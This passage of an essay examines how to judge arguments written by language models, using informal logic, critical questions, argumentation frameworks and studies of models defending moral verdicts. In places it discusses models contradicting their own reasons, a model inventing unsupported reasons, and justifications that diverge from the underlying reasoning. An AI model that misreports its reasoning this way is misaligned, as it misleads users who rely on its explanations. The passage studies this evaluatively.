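Ryu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether practice at reconstruction makes models better at other kinds of critical thinking. They trained two small models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the reconstructions and then on seven tasks, which included rating arguments, choosing the correct implicit premise and answering questions about civil procedure. Both models did better on all seven tasks than versions trained only on the tasks, though six of the fourteen gains were under one percentage point. The largest gain was on the legal task, where the smaller model's F1 score rose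 from 47 to 59. Its accuracy at choosing implicit premises, the task closest to finding P5, rose from 87 to 91 per cent.

Reconstruction practice alone had less consistent effects. Two instruction-tuned models that received it without any training on the tasks improved in eleven of fourteen comparisons, but the smaller model's score on the legal task fell from 65 to 62. Practice on fallacious arguments lowered scores, so the researchers left such arguments out of the training. The results are encouraging for small models, but they don't show how much a frontier model would gain.

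Other researchers have tested whether models can recognise fallacies, which are common kinds of bad argument. Hitchcock (2014) notes that Johnson and Blair matched their three criteria to three groups of fallacies: irrelevant reason, problematic premise and hasty conclusion. A model that could reliably recognise irrelevant reasons and hasty conclusions would be useful for judging whether premises support a conclusion.

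Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz (2025), in *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, gave three OpenAI models 86 short fallacious arguments. Half came from a textbook on pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats fallacies as violations of ten rules for resolving a disagreement. The other half were slight variations on the textbook examples. The models had to name the broken rule and explain the violation, and an answer counted as correct only if both parts were. The table gives the share of correct answers.

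| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| With the ten rules | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| With a worked example of the reasoning | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Giving the models the definitions of the rules made two of the three perform worse, while an example of the reasoning helped all three. Even with an example, GPT-4o got none of the four violations of the relevance rule right, although four cases are too few to prove much. The high scores in the last row may be partly due to the examples drawing on the textbook's own explanations and to half the test items closely resembling the other half.

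This test is harder than what the resident needs in one way, because a model can correctly classify an argument as bad and still name the wrong one of ten technical rules. Every argument in the set was fallacious, which makes the test easier in another way and means the scores don't show how often the models would wrongly report a fallacy in a good argument. Newer models have also replaced all three that were tested.

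In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied relevance and sufficiency more directly. They asked four open models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, whether texts from five datasets were toxic and why. They then asked each model whether its reasons were enough or whether it needed more. If the model had called a text toxic, they also showed it each reason separately and asked whether that reason would be enough. If it had called the text harmless, they removed one reason at a time and asked whether it needed any reasons beyond those that remained.

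The models gave plausible reasons at first but handled the later questions badly. The largest, Llama-70B, reaffirmed its full list of reasons in more than 90 per cent of cases. For roughly half of the texts, Llama-8B answered that its list was enough, yet it supplied further reasons at least 80 per cent of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1 for treating a single reason as sufficient, Llama-8B averaged 0.36 and the other three models scored below 0.15 on every dataset. Two of the models often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

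The contradictions are a real failing, but the low sufficiency scores are harder to interpret. Mothilal and colleagues assume that any one reason for calling a text toxic should be enough, because a single violation makes a text unsafe. But an ambiguous word and a hostile tone might each be weak evidence and still be enough together, as in a conductive argument. A model that said neither was sufficient alone would then be right, but would lose points. The relevance score also mostly measures how confidently the model generated its reasons, and gives less weight to how similar they are to the text. The researchers acknowledge that they had no human judgements to compare with their scores. Their study is therefore good evidence that these models were inconsistent about their own reasons, but weaker evidence about whether those reasons supported the verdicts. To judge whether frontier models'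 arguments are sufficient, researchers would need to score those arguments directly.

### A repeatable method or trained judgement

To score a model's judgement of sufficiency, researchers need their own way of reaching the right answer. Hansen asks whether informal logic has one. He imagines a scholar with a grant to assess all the arguments in a public controversy, whose only helpers are intelligent graduate students with no training in the subject. If the students rely on intuition, their verdicts will probably vary widely, and they won't be able to justify them. They need a method, which for Hansen means a standard that an argument can be seen to meet, a set of concepts and a technique for applying them.

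Hansen finds that several approaches in informal logic can take this form. In the philosopher Alec Fisher's approach, which Hansen calls "thinking about it", the evaluator judges whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false by the standards of the relevant field. In another approach, the evaluator matches an argument to a common scheme and asks the critical questions that go with it. Hansen compares these approaches with formal logic on how easily people can learn and use them, how much trained users would agree, how often their verdicts would be correct, and how many kinds of argument they cover.

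| | Formal logic | "Thinking about it" | Argument schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of learning | Low | High | Low to medium |
| Ease of use | Depends on the argument | Medium | Medium to high |
| Agreement among users | High | Depends on shared knowledge | Medium to high |
| Correct verdicts | Low | Depends on knowledge and imagination | Medium |
| Range of arguments | Narrow | Wide | Medium |

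Hansen stresses that these ratings are guesses, and he wants experiments to test them. His distinction between agreement and correctness is useful whatever the experiments show. People using formal logic would all agree that the ward argument is invalid as the model wrote it and valid once P5 is added, but the board can't learn from either verdict how good the argument is.

Botting (2013), in *The Irrelevance Of Relevance*, argues that a theory of relevance is neither desirable nor possible, and that informal logic can manage with judgements of relevance that nobody can analyse further. Blair, a founder of the three-criteria approach, still defends the criteria thirty years on in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, but in "much-modified roles".

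Judging by the ward argument, a method can only partly help the resident decide whether the premises support the conclusion. To answer Fisher's question, she tries to imagine a town in which P1 to P4 are true and the ward should still stay open, and other people can do the same. Whether they think of borrowing midwives depends on what they know about hospitals. Two people who both think of it may still disagree about how likely the arrangement is to last, and so about whether the premises are sufficient.

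## What it means for an argument to survive challenge

When the resident thought of borrowing midwives from a larger hospital, she found an objection to the ward argument. The model's answer doesn't mention this objection, so she can't tell whether supporters of closure have a good reply. Some philosophers think an argument is incomplete if it leaves well-known objections unanswered, however well its premises support its conclusion.

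### The dialectical tier

Ralph Johnson argued in *Manifest Rationality* (2000) that premises and a conclusion are only the core of an argument. He held that an argument also needs a "dialectical tier", in which the arguer answers the standard objections and deals with alternative positions.

Johnson's reason is that people argue to persuade others rationally, and those others must be able to see that accepting the conclusion is rational. Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, explains that listeners with an unanswered objection can't see this, even if the objection is mistaken. If the resident thinks the hospital could borrow midwives, she has no good reason to accept closure until somebody tells her why it couldn't.

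*The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (Johnson, 2002) takes an example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argues that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they cannot be wrong. He then considers the objection that suppressing a false opinion assumes no more than any other decision a government makes on its own judgement. Mill replies that it assumes much more. People may presume that an opinion is true if nobody has refuted it despite every opportunity to try, but a government that silences critics takes that opportunity away.

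Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, adds a reason that applies even when nobody needs persuading. A cogent argument doesn't guarantee its conclusion, so there can also be a cogent argument against that conclusion. Someone who has read only the case for closing the ward doesn't know whether the case for keeping it open is just as good.

T. Edward Damer's textbook *Attacking Faulty Reasoning*, first published in 1980, also requires a good argument to answer objections. Besides a sound structure and relevant, acceptable and sufficient premises, the argument needs an "effective rebuttal" of serious challenges and of the strongest arguments for rival positions. Arguers violate this criterion if they misrepresent an opponent's view (a straw man) or change the subject (a red herring). By Damer's standard, the ward argument would fail even if the resident could verify all its premises, because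 the model answered no objections.

Govier agrees that arguers should answer objections but doesn't count the answers as part of the argument. Logicians have long used "argument" to mean premises and a conclusion, and objections usually come after someone has presented those. She calls the answers supplementary arguments, and the main argument together with these answers a case for the position. Johnson later said that only the paradigm case of an argument has a dialectical tier. Whichever terms we use, the model gave the resident an argument for closure but not yet a full case for it.

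### The regress of replies

Govier concluded that Johnson's dialectical tier would be "a staircase that mounts forever", because a reply to an objection is also an argument. If every argument needs a dialectical tier, then every reply in that tier needs its own, and so do the replies in each new tier.

Lowering the standard for replies does not easily avoid this. If any reply will do, a councillor could answer the point about borrowed midwives with something irrelevant, such as praise for the hospital's car park. If a reply only has to be cogent, it may still face a serious objection of its own, and that possibility was the reason for wanting a dialectical tier.

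Johnson answered in part that he meant only paradigm cases, but he acknowledged Hansen's point that the regress starts again within those cases. He also compared replies with premises. An arguer may have to support a premise with another argument, and then support that argument's premises too, yet nobody concludes that arguing is impossible. Whatever ends the series of premises might also end the series of replies.

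Aikin describes several ways in which a regress of challenges and replies could end. Some replies rest on experience or intuition rather than on further argument, and others rest on a whole theory that has succeeded in explaining and predicting. Perhaps the regress never properly ends, and people stop because they are tired, bored or hungry, on the understanding that anyone may reopen the question. *Epistemic and dialectical regress* (2009) argues that the regress is not worrying even if speakers must defend every assertion that somebody challenges.

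The regress is fatal only if arguers must answer every possible objection before their argument counts as good. If they have to answer only the objections that people have actually raised, the list is finite at any given time. But the verdict then applies only to that time. Govier imagines completing a case on 30 November 1997 and finding that someone has raised a new objection the next day. She accepts this because few questions worth arguing about are settled for good.

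### Which objections need an answer

Govier distinguishes an exhaustive case from a good one. To make an exhaustive case, an arguer needs a cogent main argument and must fairly represent every objection and alternative position that anyone has put forward so far. The arguer must then either answer each with a cogent argument or amend the original position. A good case needs to address only the significant objections and alternatives.

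To judge an objection's significance, Govier considers how much damage it would do if correct and how seriously the audience takes it. She thinks an arguer should answer even a silly objection if the audience thinks it important. She later suggested a minimum for everyday use: one alternative position, one objection to the conclusion and one objection to the argument.

Johnson (2007), in *Anticipating Objections as a Way of Coping With Dissensus*, complains that this minimum is arbitrary and ignores how strong the objections are. He would give priority to objections that are strong, close to the arguer's position and salient (prominent in the debate), though he admits that these notions are still largely metaphorical and not yet a developed doctrine. Salience is a poor guide to a new argument from a language model, because nobody in the town has discussed the argument yet and its most serious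 flaw may not be prominent.

Other critics think that Johnson asks too much. According to Aikin, Jonathan Adler argued that people have limited time and must divide the work of inquiry, and Amy Ohler argued that it is irrational to answer criticism one knows to be misguided. Aikin replies that an argument can be good in itself without being good for a particular audience. For example, an obstetrician who knows why an objection fails may have an excellent argument without answering it, but a resident who doesn't know why it fails still has a reason to doubt the conclusion.

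Johnson requires an arguer to state objections accurately, answer them adequately and choose the appropriate ones. A reader can often check the answers on the page, but can't judge the choice of objections without knowing which ones the arguer left out. For example, a model could easily concede that some residents are sentimental about the ward and reply that safety matters more. This would make the argument look balanced even though the model had answered only an easy objection.

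### Presumption and critical questions

Critical questions give readers a list of objections that the arguer didn't choose. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued dozens of argument schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning, and the critical questions for each. As Godden and Walton (2007) explain, an argument that fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion and moves the burden of proof to the objector. Asking a critical question removes the presumption and moves the burden back to the arguer, who can restore the presumption with a satisfactory answer.

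Walton's scheme for argument from expert opinion runs as follows:

- **Premise.** E is an expert in the field to which claim A belongs.
- **Premise.** E asserts that A is true.
- **Conclusion.** A is presumably true.

Suppose the resident asks the model to support P2, and it replies that an obstetrician, Professor Lind, has said that units with few births have worse outcomes. (Professor Lind, like the ward, is made up for this example.) The resident can now ask Walton's six questions.

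| Critical question | What the resident might find |
|---|---|
| How credible is E as an expert? | No hospital or university has heard of Professor Lind. |
| Is E an expert in the right field? | Lind delivers babies but has never compared outcomes between hospitals. |
| What did E say that implies A? | Lind wrote about units with under 100 births a year, and this ward expects 400. |
| Is E personally reliable as a source? | A company that wants to run a larger, central unit pays Lind as an adviser. |
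| Do other experts agree? | Two recent reviews reached opposite conclusions. |
| What evidence does E have? | Lind was giving an impression from a long career. |

Before she asks any questions, the resident may presume that P2 is true. Once she asks what Lind actually wrote, she should stop presuming it until someone produces the passage and it turns out to cover units of this size. She may then presume P2 again until another question removes the presumption. *Visualization Tools, Argumentation Schemes and Expert Opinion Evidence* concludes that an argument's worth depends on its status as the dialogue continues.

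A critic could abuse this system by asking all six questions about every expert, which takes a few seconds and could suspend almost any argument. Walton and Godden's *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes* lists the link between these questions and the burden of proof among the unsolved problems. Walton and Gordon's *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument* compares two computer models that treat the questions as premises an opponent can defeat. It seems fair to require evidence for some questions but not others. Anyone who cites an expert should be able to say what the expert wrote, so asking for this is enough to suspend the argument. A critic who suggests that the expert is corrupt is making an accusation and should have some evidence for it.

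The expert-opinion scheme tests only P2. The argument as a whole recommends closure as a means to safety, so it fits Walton's scheme for practical reasoning. One of that scheme's critical questions is whether there are other means to the same goal, which would have led the resident to the option of borrowing midwives. Critical questions can therefore make up for a challenger's lack of imagination, but they don't supply local knowledge. The next section describes a protocol for putting critical questions to language models.

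### Attacks on the premise, the inference and the conclusion

An objection can attack an argument in three places:

- **A premise.** The ward manager says that only two of the thirty staff plan to leave, so P3 is false.
- **The inference.** A councillor says that the hospital could borrow midwives, so closure doesn't follow even if P1 to P4 are true.
- **The conclusion.** A regional review has compared both options and found that mothers would be safer if the ward stayed open. This is a reason to reject closure, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with the argument for it.

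After a successful attack on a premise or the inference, the resident should go back to whatever she would have believed without the argument. A successful attack on the conclusion gives her a reason to believe the opposite.

Aikin draws a related distinction between "undercutting" and "rebutting" a claim. A witness's motive to lie undercuts the testimony but leaves open whether it is true. A reliable video that contradicts the witness rebuts the claim by giving a reason to think it false. Either kind of attack can target a premise as well as a conclusion. The model's lack of access to the staff undercuts P3, and the manager's figures rebut it.

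Aikin also distinguishes replies that restore the original justification from replies that provide a new one. If the manager's figures are five years old, pointing this out restores whatever support P3 had before. If the model instead responds that the building is unsafe, it has given a new argument for closure, and the argument from staffing has not survived. Johnson similarly holds that a successful reply must not contradict the arguer's premises or require any essential change to the argument. In a long exchange, a model can keep supplying new reasons for the same conclusion while every earlier one fails, so it is worth checking whether each reply defends the original argument or replaces it.

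### Rules for a reasonable discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, the founders of pragma-dialectics, judge reasonableness by the procedure people use to resolve a disagreement. Garssen (2023), in *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines*, describes their ideal procedure, a "critical discussion" between a protagonist who defends a standpoint and an antagonist who doubts it. It has four stages:

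1. **Confrontation.** The parties make clear what they disagree about.
2. **Opening.** They agree on how to conduct the discussion and on what they both accept.
3. **Argumentation.** The protagonist defends the standpoint against the antagonist's doubts and criticisms.
4. **Conclusion.** They decide whether the protagonist can maintain the standpoint or must withdraw it.

Each stage has rules. Rule 1 allows the parties to put forward any standpoint and to question any standpoint. Under Rule 8, the protagonist successfully defends an inference if it passes a check by both parties. If the protagonist has stated all the reasoning, the parties check whether it is valid. Otherwise, they reconstruct the reasoning, identify its argument scheme and ask the critical questions for that scheme.

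On this view, a discussion can be unreasonable even if the argument for its outcome is good. Suppose the chair of the hospital board forbids questions about staffing and the board then agrees to close the ward. The chair has broken Rule 1, so the board hasn't resolved the disagreement reasonably, whether or not closing the ward is wise.

Garssen insists that a standpoint that passes the procedure has "survived" a test but has not been justified. The theory follows the philosopher Karl Popper's view that human reason is fallible and that people should look for errors in their opinions instead of trying to prove them right. Survival therefore means less in this theory than its critics sometimes suppose.

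Harvey Siegel and John Biro object that two people can follow all the rules and still reach an unjustified conclusion because they share a false belief. If everyone at the meeting has heard that the midwives are leaving, they will accept P3 at the opening stage and never test it. Garssen replies that no theory of argument has infallible criteria for identifying true beliefs, and that people often have to ask experts. This is right, but the residents can phone the ward manager without such criteria. A procedure that never prompts them to call leaves out the most useful test of P3.

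Siegel and Biro also worry about people who share a bad rule of reasoning. Garssen calls the result a "quasi-resolution", because the antagonist has missed a flaw and the disagreement is not really resolved. He adds that people nearly always discover this afterwards or learn it from an outsider. The parties therefore can't tell from their agreement whether they have really resolved the disagreement. Fair rules let an objector speak, but the value of the test also depends on how good the objector is.

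### Working out which arguments stand

When a discussion includes objections, replies and objections to the replies, people can lose track of which arguments still hold. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a method for working this out. His abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which others, and it leaves out everything else about them.

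A set of arguments *S* defends an argument if some member of *S* attacks each of that argument's attackers. Let *F*(*S*) be the set of all arguments that *S* defends. The arguments that stand form the grounded extension, which is the set reached by starting with the empty set, ∅, and applying *F* repeatedly until the result stops changing. An argument with no attackers needs no defence, so it enters at the first step. Even a cautious reader should accept the arguments in the grounded extension, given the recorded attacks.

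Take three arguments about the ward:

- **A.** The ward should close.
- **B.** Longer journeys would put mothers at risk. (B attacks A.)
- **C.** Ambulances staffed by midwives would remove that risk. (C attacks B.)

The calculation is:

*F*(∅) = {C}

*F*({C}) = {A, C}

*F*({A, C}) = {A, C}

Nothing attacks C, so it enters first. C attacks B, which is A's only attacker, so C defends A and A enters next. The third step adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C}, and the argument for closure stands.

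Now suppose that someone adds a fourth argument:

- **D.** The hospital can't find midwives to staff the ambulances. (D attacks C.)

*F*(∅) = {D}

*F*({D}) = {B, D}

*F*({B, D}) = {B, D}

D defeats C, so A no longer has a defense against B. The grounded extension is {B, D}, which excludes A, the argument for closure, even though nobody has changed A or raised a new direct objection to it.

*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) uses a shortcut for chains like this one. The first argument stands if the chain contains an odd number of arguments and falls if it contains an even number. If several separate chains lead to the first argument, it stands only if each attacking chain has an even number of arguments. If nobody answered the point about borrowed midwives, it would be an attacking chain of one,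 and A would fall regardless of the argument about ambulances.

Steging and colleagues turned such graphs into puzzles about witnesses who accuse one another of lying, and gave them to seven language models. GPT-4o-mini answered 54 per cent of the single-chain puzzles correctly; answering "yes" every time would have scored 52 per cent. The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have followed. But a short program can solve these puzzles perfectly, and the difficult part is deciding which arguments and attacks to record in the graph.

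The method also applies when two arguments attack each other. If the regional review supports keeping the ward open, the argument from that review and A attack each other. Each has an attacker, so *F*(∅) is empty and neither argument enters the grounded extension. Dung also defined preferred extensions, which are the largest sets that contain no internal attacks and defend all their members. Here there are two, one containing each argument. A cautious reader would suspend judgement, but a board that has to decide would need to know which argument is stronger, and the framework does not represent strength.

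Ignoring strength also means a poor objection counts as much as a good one. D defeated C above without any evidence that midwives were hard to find. A user could ask a model for a fifth argument, perhaps that retired midwives would staff the ambulances, and A would survive again. A sixth could then defeat A, and the verdict on closure would change each time even though no one had learned anything about the town.

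### When survival is informative

Whether an argument survives therefore depends on which objections people have raised and which they have allowed to count. How much its survival reveals depends on how likely the challenge was to expose a flaw if there was one. Suppose there is an even chance that the ward argument has a serious flaw, and a challenger who finds 80 per cent of such flaws examines it and finds none. If the challenger never reports a flaw that isn't there, the chance that the argument has no serious flaw rises from 50 to about 83 per cent (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)). With a challenger who finds only 10 per cent of serious flaws, it rises to just 53 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

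A useful challenger must be able to find flaws in an argument and want to find them. People are often bad at challenging their own views. Govier describes a study in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people about the causes of school failure, unemployment and reoffending. Half of them could not state an objection to their own view, and between 30 and 40 per cent could not describe a different one. Someone who wants the argument to fail is usually a better challenger. The midwives' union would probably look harder for a flaw in the case for closure than the councillor who proposed it. A second challenger adds much less if both would miss the same flaws, as two copies of one model might.

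The challenger also needs access to evidence. Someone who has only the model's answer can notice that it leaves out alternatives to closure, but can't discover that P3 is false. If P3 survives their questions, that is no evidence that the staff plan to leave, however clever the questions are. The ward manager could test P3 better, even without knowing any logic.

The argument also has to be open to attack. *McMaster University's Ralph Johnson* lists a principle of vulnerability among Johnson's rules, under which arguers must expose their arguments to criticism. P2 is so vague that its defender could dismiss every contrary study as being about the wrong kind of unit, so no amount of evidence would refute it.

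Finally, the parties need to agree on a rule for when to stop before they start. In the ambulance example, supporters of closure would like to stop after C and opponents after D. If either side can end the discussion when it is ahead, the result depends on who controls the timing. The board could publish the argument, accept objections until a fixed date, allow one reply to each and ignore any factual claim without evidence. It should allow more time for a decision that is hard to reverse, and reopen the question if important new evidence appears.

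### From surviving to being reasonable or true

An argument that has survived a demanding challenge has a good claim to be reasonable, but its premises must still be acceptable to the reader. If nobody questioned P3, or if everyone who did lacked access to the staff, the resident has no more reason to believe it than she had before. She also needs to be able to find out who criticised the argument and what they said. Otherwise, the model's statement that its argument has withstood criticism is only another unverified premise.

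Failing to answer an objection doesn't always make an argument unreasonable. Few people can explain what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible, but they are right to keep believing that things move, because their evidence for motion is much stronger than their reasons to trust any step of Zeno's reasoning. Similarly, a midwife may be unable to answer a statistician's technical point and still have good grounds for her view. The resident should ask how likely the objection is to be correct, as well as whether the midwife had a reply.

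An argument that has survived serious criticism can still have a false conclusion, as other reasonable arguments can. The case for closing the ward and the case for keeping it open might both survive, yet at least one of their conclusions must be false. A later section covers experiments on whether the true side tends to win when two models argue against each other.

A well-tested argument can still be wrong. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the rate at which the Earth loses heat to calculate that it was probably between 20 and 400 million years old. Many geologists thought the Earth was older, and they had the ability and motive to find his mistake, but the calculation held up for decades. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that the Earth could be far older if its interior carried heat better than Kelvin had assumed. The Earth is about 4.5 billion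 years old, more than ten times Kelvin's highest figure.

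## How well models defend their own arguments

So far the resident has judged the ward argument without asking the model to defend it. A councillor who proposed closing the ward would have to answer questions at a public meeting, and the resident can question the model too. Researchers at first judged models' arguments as finished texts, but more recently they have scored how well models answer questions about those arguments.

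### A newspaper article by GPT-3

In September 2020 the *Guardian* published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The newspaper had asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released before ChatGPT, for about 500 words on why people have nothing to fear from AI. In *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, Hinton and Wagemans evaluated the article using a procedure from informal logic. They identified each argument's type, then checked whether the argument was relevant and added anything to its premise, whether the premise and the inference were acceptable, and whether the language was clear. They rejected an argument if it failed any of these checks.

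Nine of the seventeen paragraphs contained an argument. Leaving out repetitions and counterarguments, the researchers examined five in detail:

- People don't have to worry about AI because they have nothing to fear. This is circular.
- AI needs attention because other living things do. The researchers took this to mean emotional attention and rejected the comparison, since they held that an AI has no emotions.
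- GPT-3 is a servant of humans because it does only what humans program it to do. This was the only argument to pass.
- The article contributes to the debate about AI because an American reader said so. An unnamed reader is no authority.
- Robots should have rights because we have rights. The writer is supposed to be a robot, so it is unclear who "we" are.

Even the argument that passed would not have reassured many readers, because a machine that serves some humans can still harm others.

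This case shows that a model could produce familiar forms of argument that gave almost no support to their conclusions, and that researchers could find the faults using a procedure for judging human arguments. A single case can't show how often GPT-3's arguments fail. The *Guardian*'s editors assembled the article from eight outputs and cut a lot of irrelevant material, so the published text was probably better than what the model originally wrote. The verdicts also depended on how the researchers reconstructed the arguments. When they rewrote the last argument without the word "we", they found it respectable, though off topic.

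Much stronger models have replaced GPT-3, which in any case had no opportunity to reply to its critics.

### Asking models to answer critical questions

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, point out that tests of models' reasoning concentrate almost entirely on fields such as mathematics and science. Researchers can check the answers there, but nobody has an answer key for a moral dilemma. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, therefore scored how well a model could defend whatever verdict it reached. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas from a published collection called MoralChoice, using only dilemmas in which neither option is clearly better. The procedure has four phases:

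1. The model gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers collect the reasoning it produced before the verdict and the justification it then presented to the user.
2. A judge model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the main argument scheme in each text and adapts that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The original model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, score the answers.

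The judge would probably choose value-based practical reasoning for the ward argument. This is a version of the practical-reasoning scheme in which the goal is something the arguer values, such as mothers' safety.

The judges rated each answer on Govier's three conditions, acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, then rated the whole defence in the same way. Each rating was "not met", "partially met" or "fully met", which the researchers converted to 0, 0.5 and 1. A defence failed if any of these ratings was "not met". The judges also rated whether the model kept to a stable position, but this rating didn't count towards failure because it can be reasonable to change position under questioning.

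Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges would have given 7,200 scores, each from one judge for one defence. Of these, 400 are missing because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, and another 22 because of refusals and technical faults. Of the remaining 6,778 scores, 18.2 per cent were failures.

| Model | Failed on any rating | Failed on the whole defence | Average score | Stability of position |
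|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (justification only) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.5% | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 1.0% | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 9.7% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 5.6% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 29.8% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
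| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 51.1% | 0.79 | 0.53 |

Claude and Llama account for about two-thirds of the failures. Llama's result is unreliable because the model often didn't follow the required answer format, so the software couldn't separate its reasoning from its answer. Claude's failures need a different explanation, and its average score doesn't provide one, because DeepSeek V4 Pro has the same average and hardly ever failed.

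Almost all the failures concerned sufficiency. Failures of acceptability were rare, and no model failed on relevance in more than 0.5 per cent of cells, although Hinton and Wagemans had suspected that several of GPT-3's arguments were irrelevant. Claude's whole defence was insufficient in 51.1 per cent of cells, and at least one of its answers was insufficient in 22.5 per cent. For Llama, the figures were 29.8 and 46.9 per cent respectively.

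Most models typically gave a partly sufficient defence, which is much better than GPT-3's circular argument. When the judges rated whether the whole defence was sufficient, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.61, most of the other models averaged between 0.48 and 0.57, and Claude averaged 0.21 for its justifications and 0.31 for its reasoning. Henselmans and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the models can "comfortably" defend their reasoning. They cite averages that are all well above 0.5, but near-perfect marks for relevance raise those averages.

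### Hedging

Defences with low marks for the sufficiency of their answers were nearly as long as those with high marks, with median lengths of 738 and 767 words. The low-scoring defences contained more hedging. Words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could" occurred about 13 times per thousand words in them and 9 times in the rest. Expressions of doubt such as "I think" and "unclear" appeared in 27 per cent of the low-scoring defences and 19 per cent of the others. Claude used such expressions about twice as often as the other models.

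A judge found that a model had contradicted itself or abandoned its argument in only 144 cells, or 2.1 per cent. More often, a model defended its verdict at first, then weakened it when questioned without withdrawing it.

The individual ratings suggest why hedging lowers marks. Claude averaged about 0.95 for the acceptability of its answers and DeepSeek about 0.77, yet Claude's defences were far less likely to be sufficient as a whole. "Closure may be safer" is easier to accept than "closure is safer", but it gives less support to closing the ward. A cautious model can therefore do better on one of Govier's conditions and worse on another. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.4 had the highest marks for both.

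It is hard to say whether Claude's hedging was a fault. Suppose a judge asks a model whether the hospital could borrow midwives. "Closure may be unnecessary if a larger hospital would lend staff for long enough" is a good answer from a model that doesn't know whether one would, but it narrows the original claim, so the model would probably lose marks for sufficiency. A model that made up a firm reason, such as that no hospital nearby had midwives to spare, would keep its position and lose marks only if the judges noticed that nothing in the scenario supported the reason.

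Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric records only that a model has narrowed its claim, not whether the narrowing is principled or evasive. They searched the defences for explicit concessions such as "you're right" and found them in only 3.3 per cent, too few to settle the question. Other tests try to distinguish warranted concessions from capitulation. Without such a test, a low failure rate could mean either that a model had good reasons or that it was too sure of itself.

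### How far to trust the judges

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked last of the nine models, although it chose the schemes, wrote the critical questions and scored the answers, and so might have favoured its own defences. GPT-5.4 found Claude's defences insufficient at about the same rate as Claude did, so harsh self-assessment doesn't explain Claude's ranking. GPT-5.4, which ranked first, also judged its own defences, but Claude agreed with nearly all of those verdicts.

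The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6 per cent of 3,389 pairs of cells. This is good, but two judges who each failed 18 per cent of defences at random would still agree about 70 per cent of the time (0.18² + 0.82²). The actual judges disagreed about 29 per cent of Claude's defences and 30 per cent of Llama's, the two models with most of the failures. A human reviewer settled the 352 disagreements but didn't check the cases in which the judges agreed, so the review would have missed any bias the judges shared.

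Each judge gave all its ratings for a defence together, so there may also be a halo effect, in which the judge's overall impression influences every rating. Stability of position correlated with the sufficiency of the whole defence at 0.49, but part of that correlation could come from judges marking down everything about a defence that sounded unsure. Researchers could test this by asking for each rating separately, without showing the judge the others.

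The questioning was also gentler than it would be at a public meeting. Each model answered one set of questions, drawn from the scheme of its own argument, with no follow-up. The judge was not allowed to add facts to the dilemma, so nobody could object as the ward manager would, knowing that P3 was false.

### Reasoning before the verdict and justification after it

Many models now generate a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Henselmans and colleagues applied the procedure separately to each model's reasoning and its later justification, and found that the models defended the reasoning better. Across the eight models whose reasoning they could score, the reasoning scored higher than the justification on every rating except the relevance of single answers, where nearly every text got full marks. This may be surprising, since a model writes the justification for a reader.

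The advantage is small, between about 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the set-up may have caused it. Models usually can't see their earlier reasoning, so the researchers pasted it back into the conversation. A model defending its reasoning could therefore see both texts, while a model defending its justification could see only the justification. The researchers say they can't rule this out. They didn't run a control in which they pasted the justification back in the same way.

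Length is a less convincing explanation. The reasoning was usually 1.5 to 5 times as long as the justification, which gave the judges more to approve of, but GLM 5.1 had the largest difference in length and the smallest overall advantage. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning supplied by the companies, which can misrepresent the original. For those two models, the researchers were therefore comparing the justification with a second text that may also be a tidied version.

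In between 20 and 42 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model, the justification also followed a different argument scheme from the reasoning. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8 per cent of the reasoning to 16 per cent of the justifications, while value-based practical reasoning fell from 72 to 67 per cent. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models recast their arguments in whatever form is easiest to defend briefly. A single judge assigned all the schemes, so inconsistent labelling may explain some of the mismatches, but it wouldn't easily explain the shift towards consequences. Someone who reads only the justification could think that the model gives more weight to consequences, and less to values, than its reasoning suggests.

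### The facsimile problem

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues named the "facsimile problem", which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. A model that answers critical questions well might be doing either.

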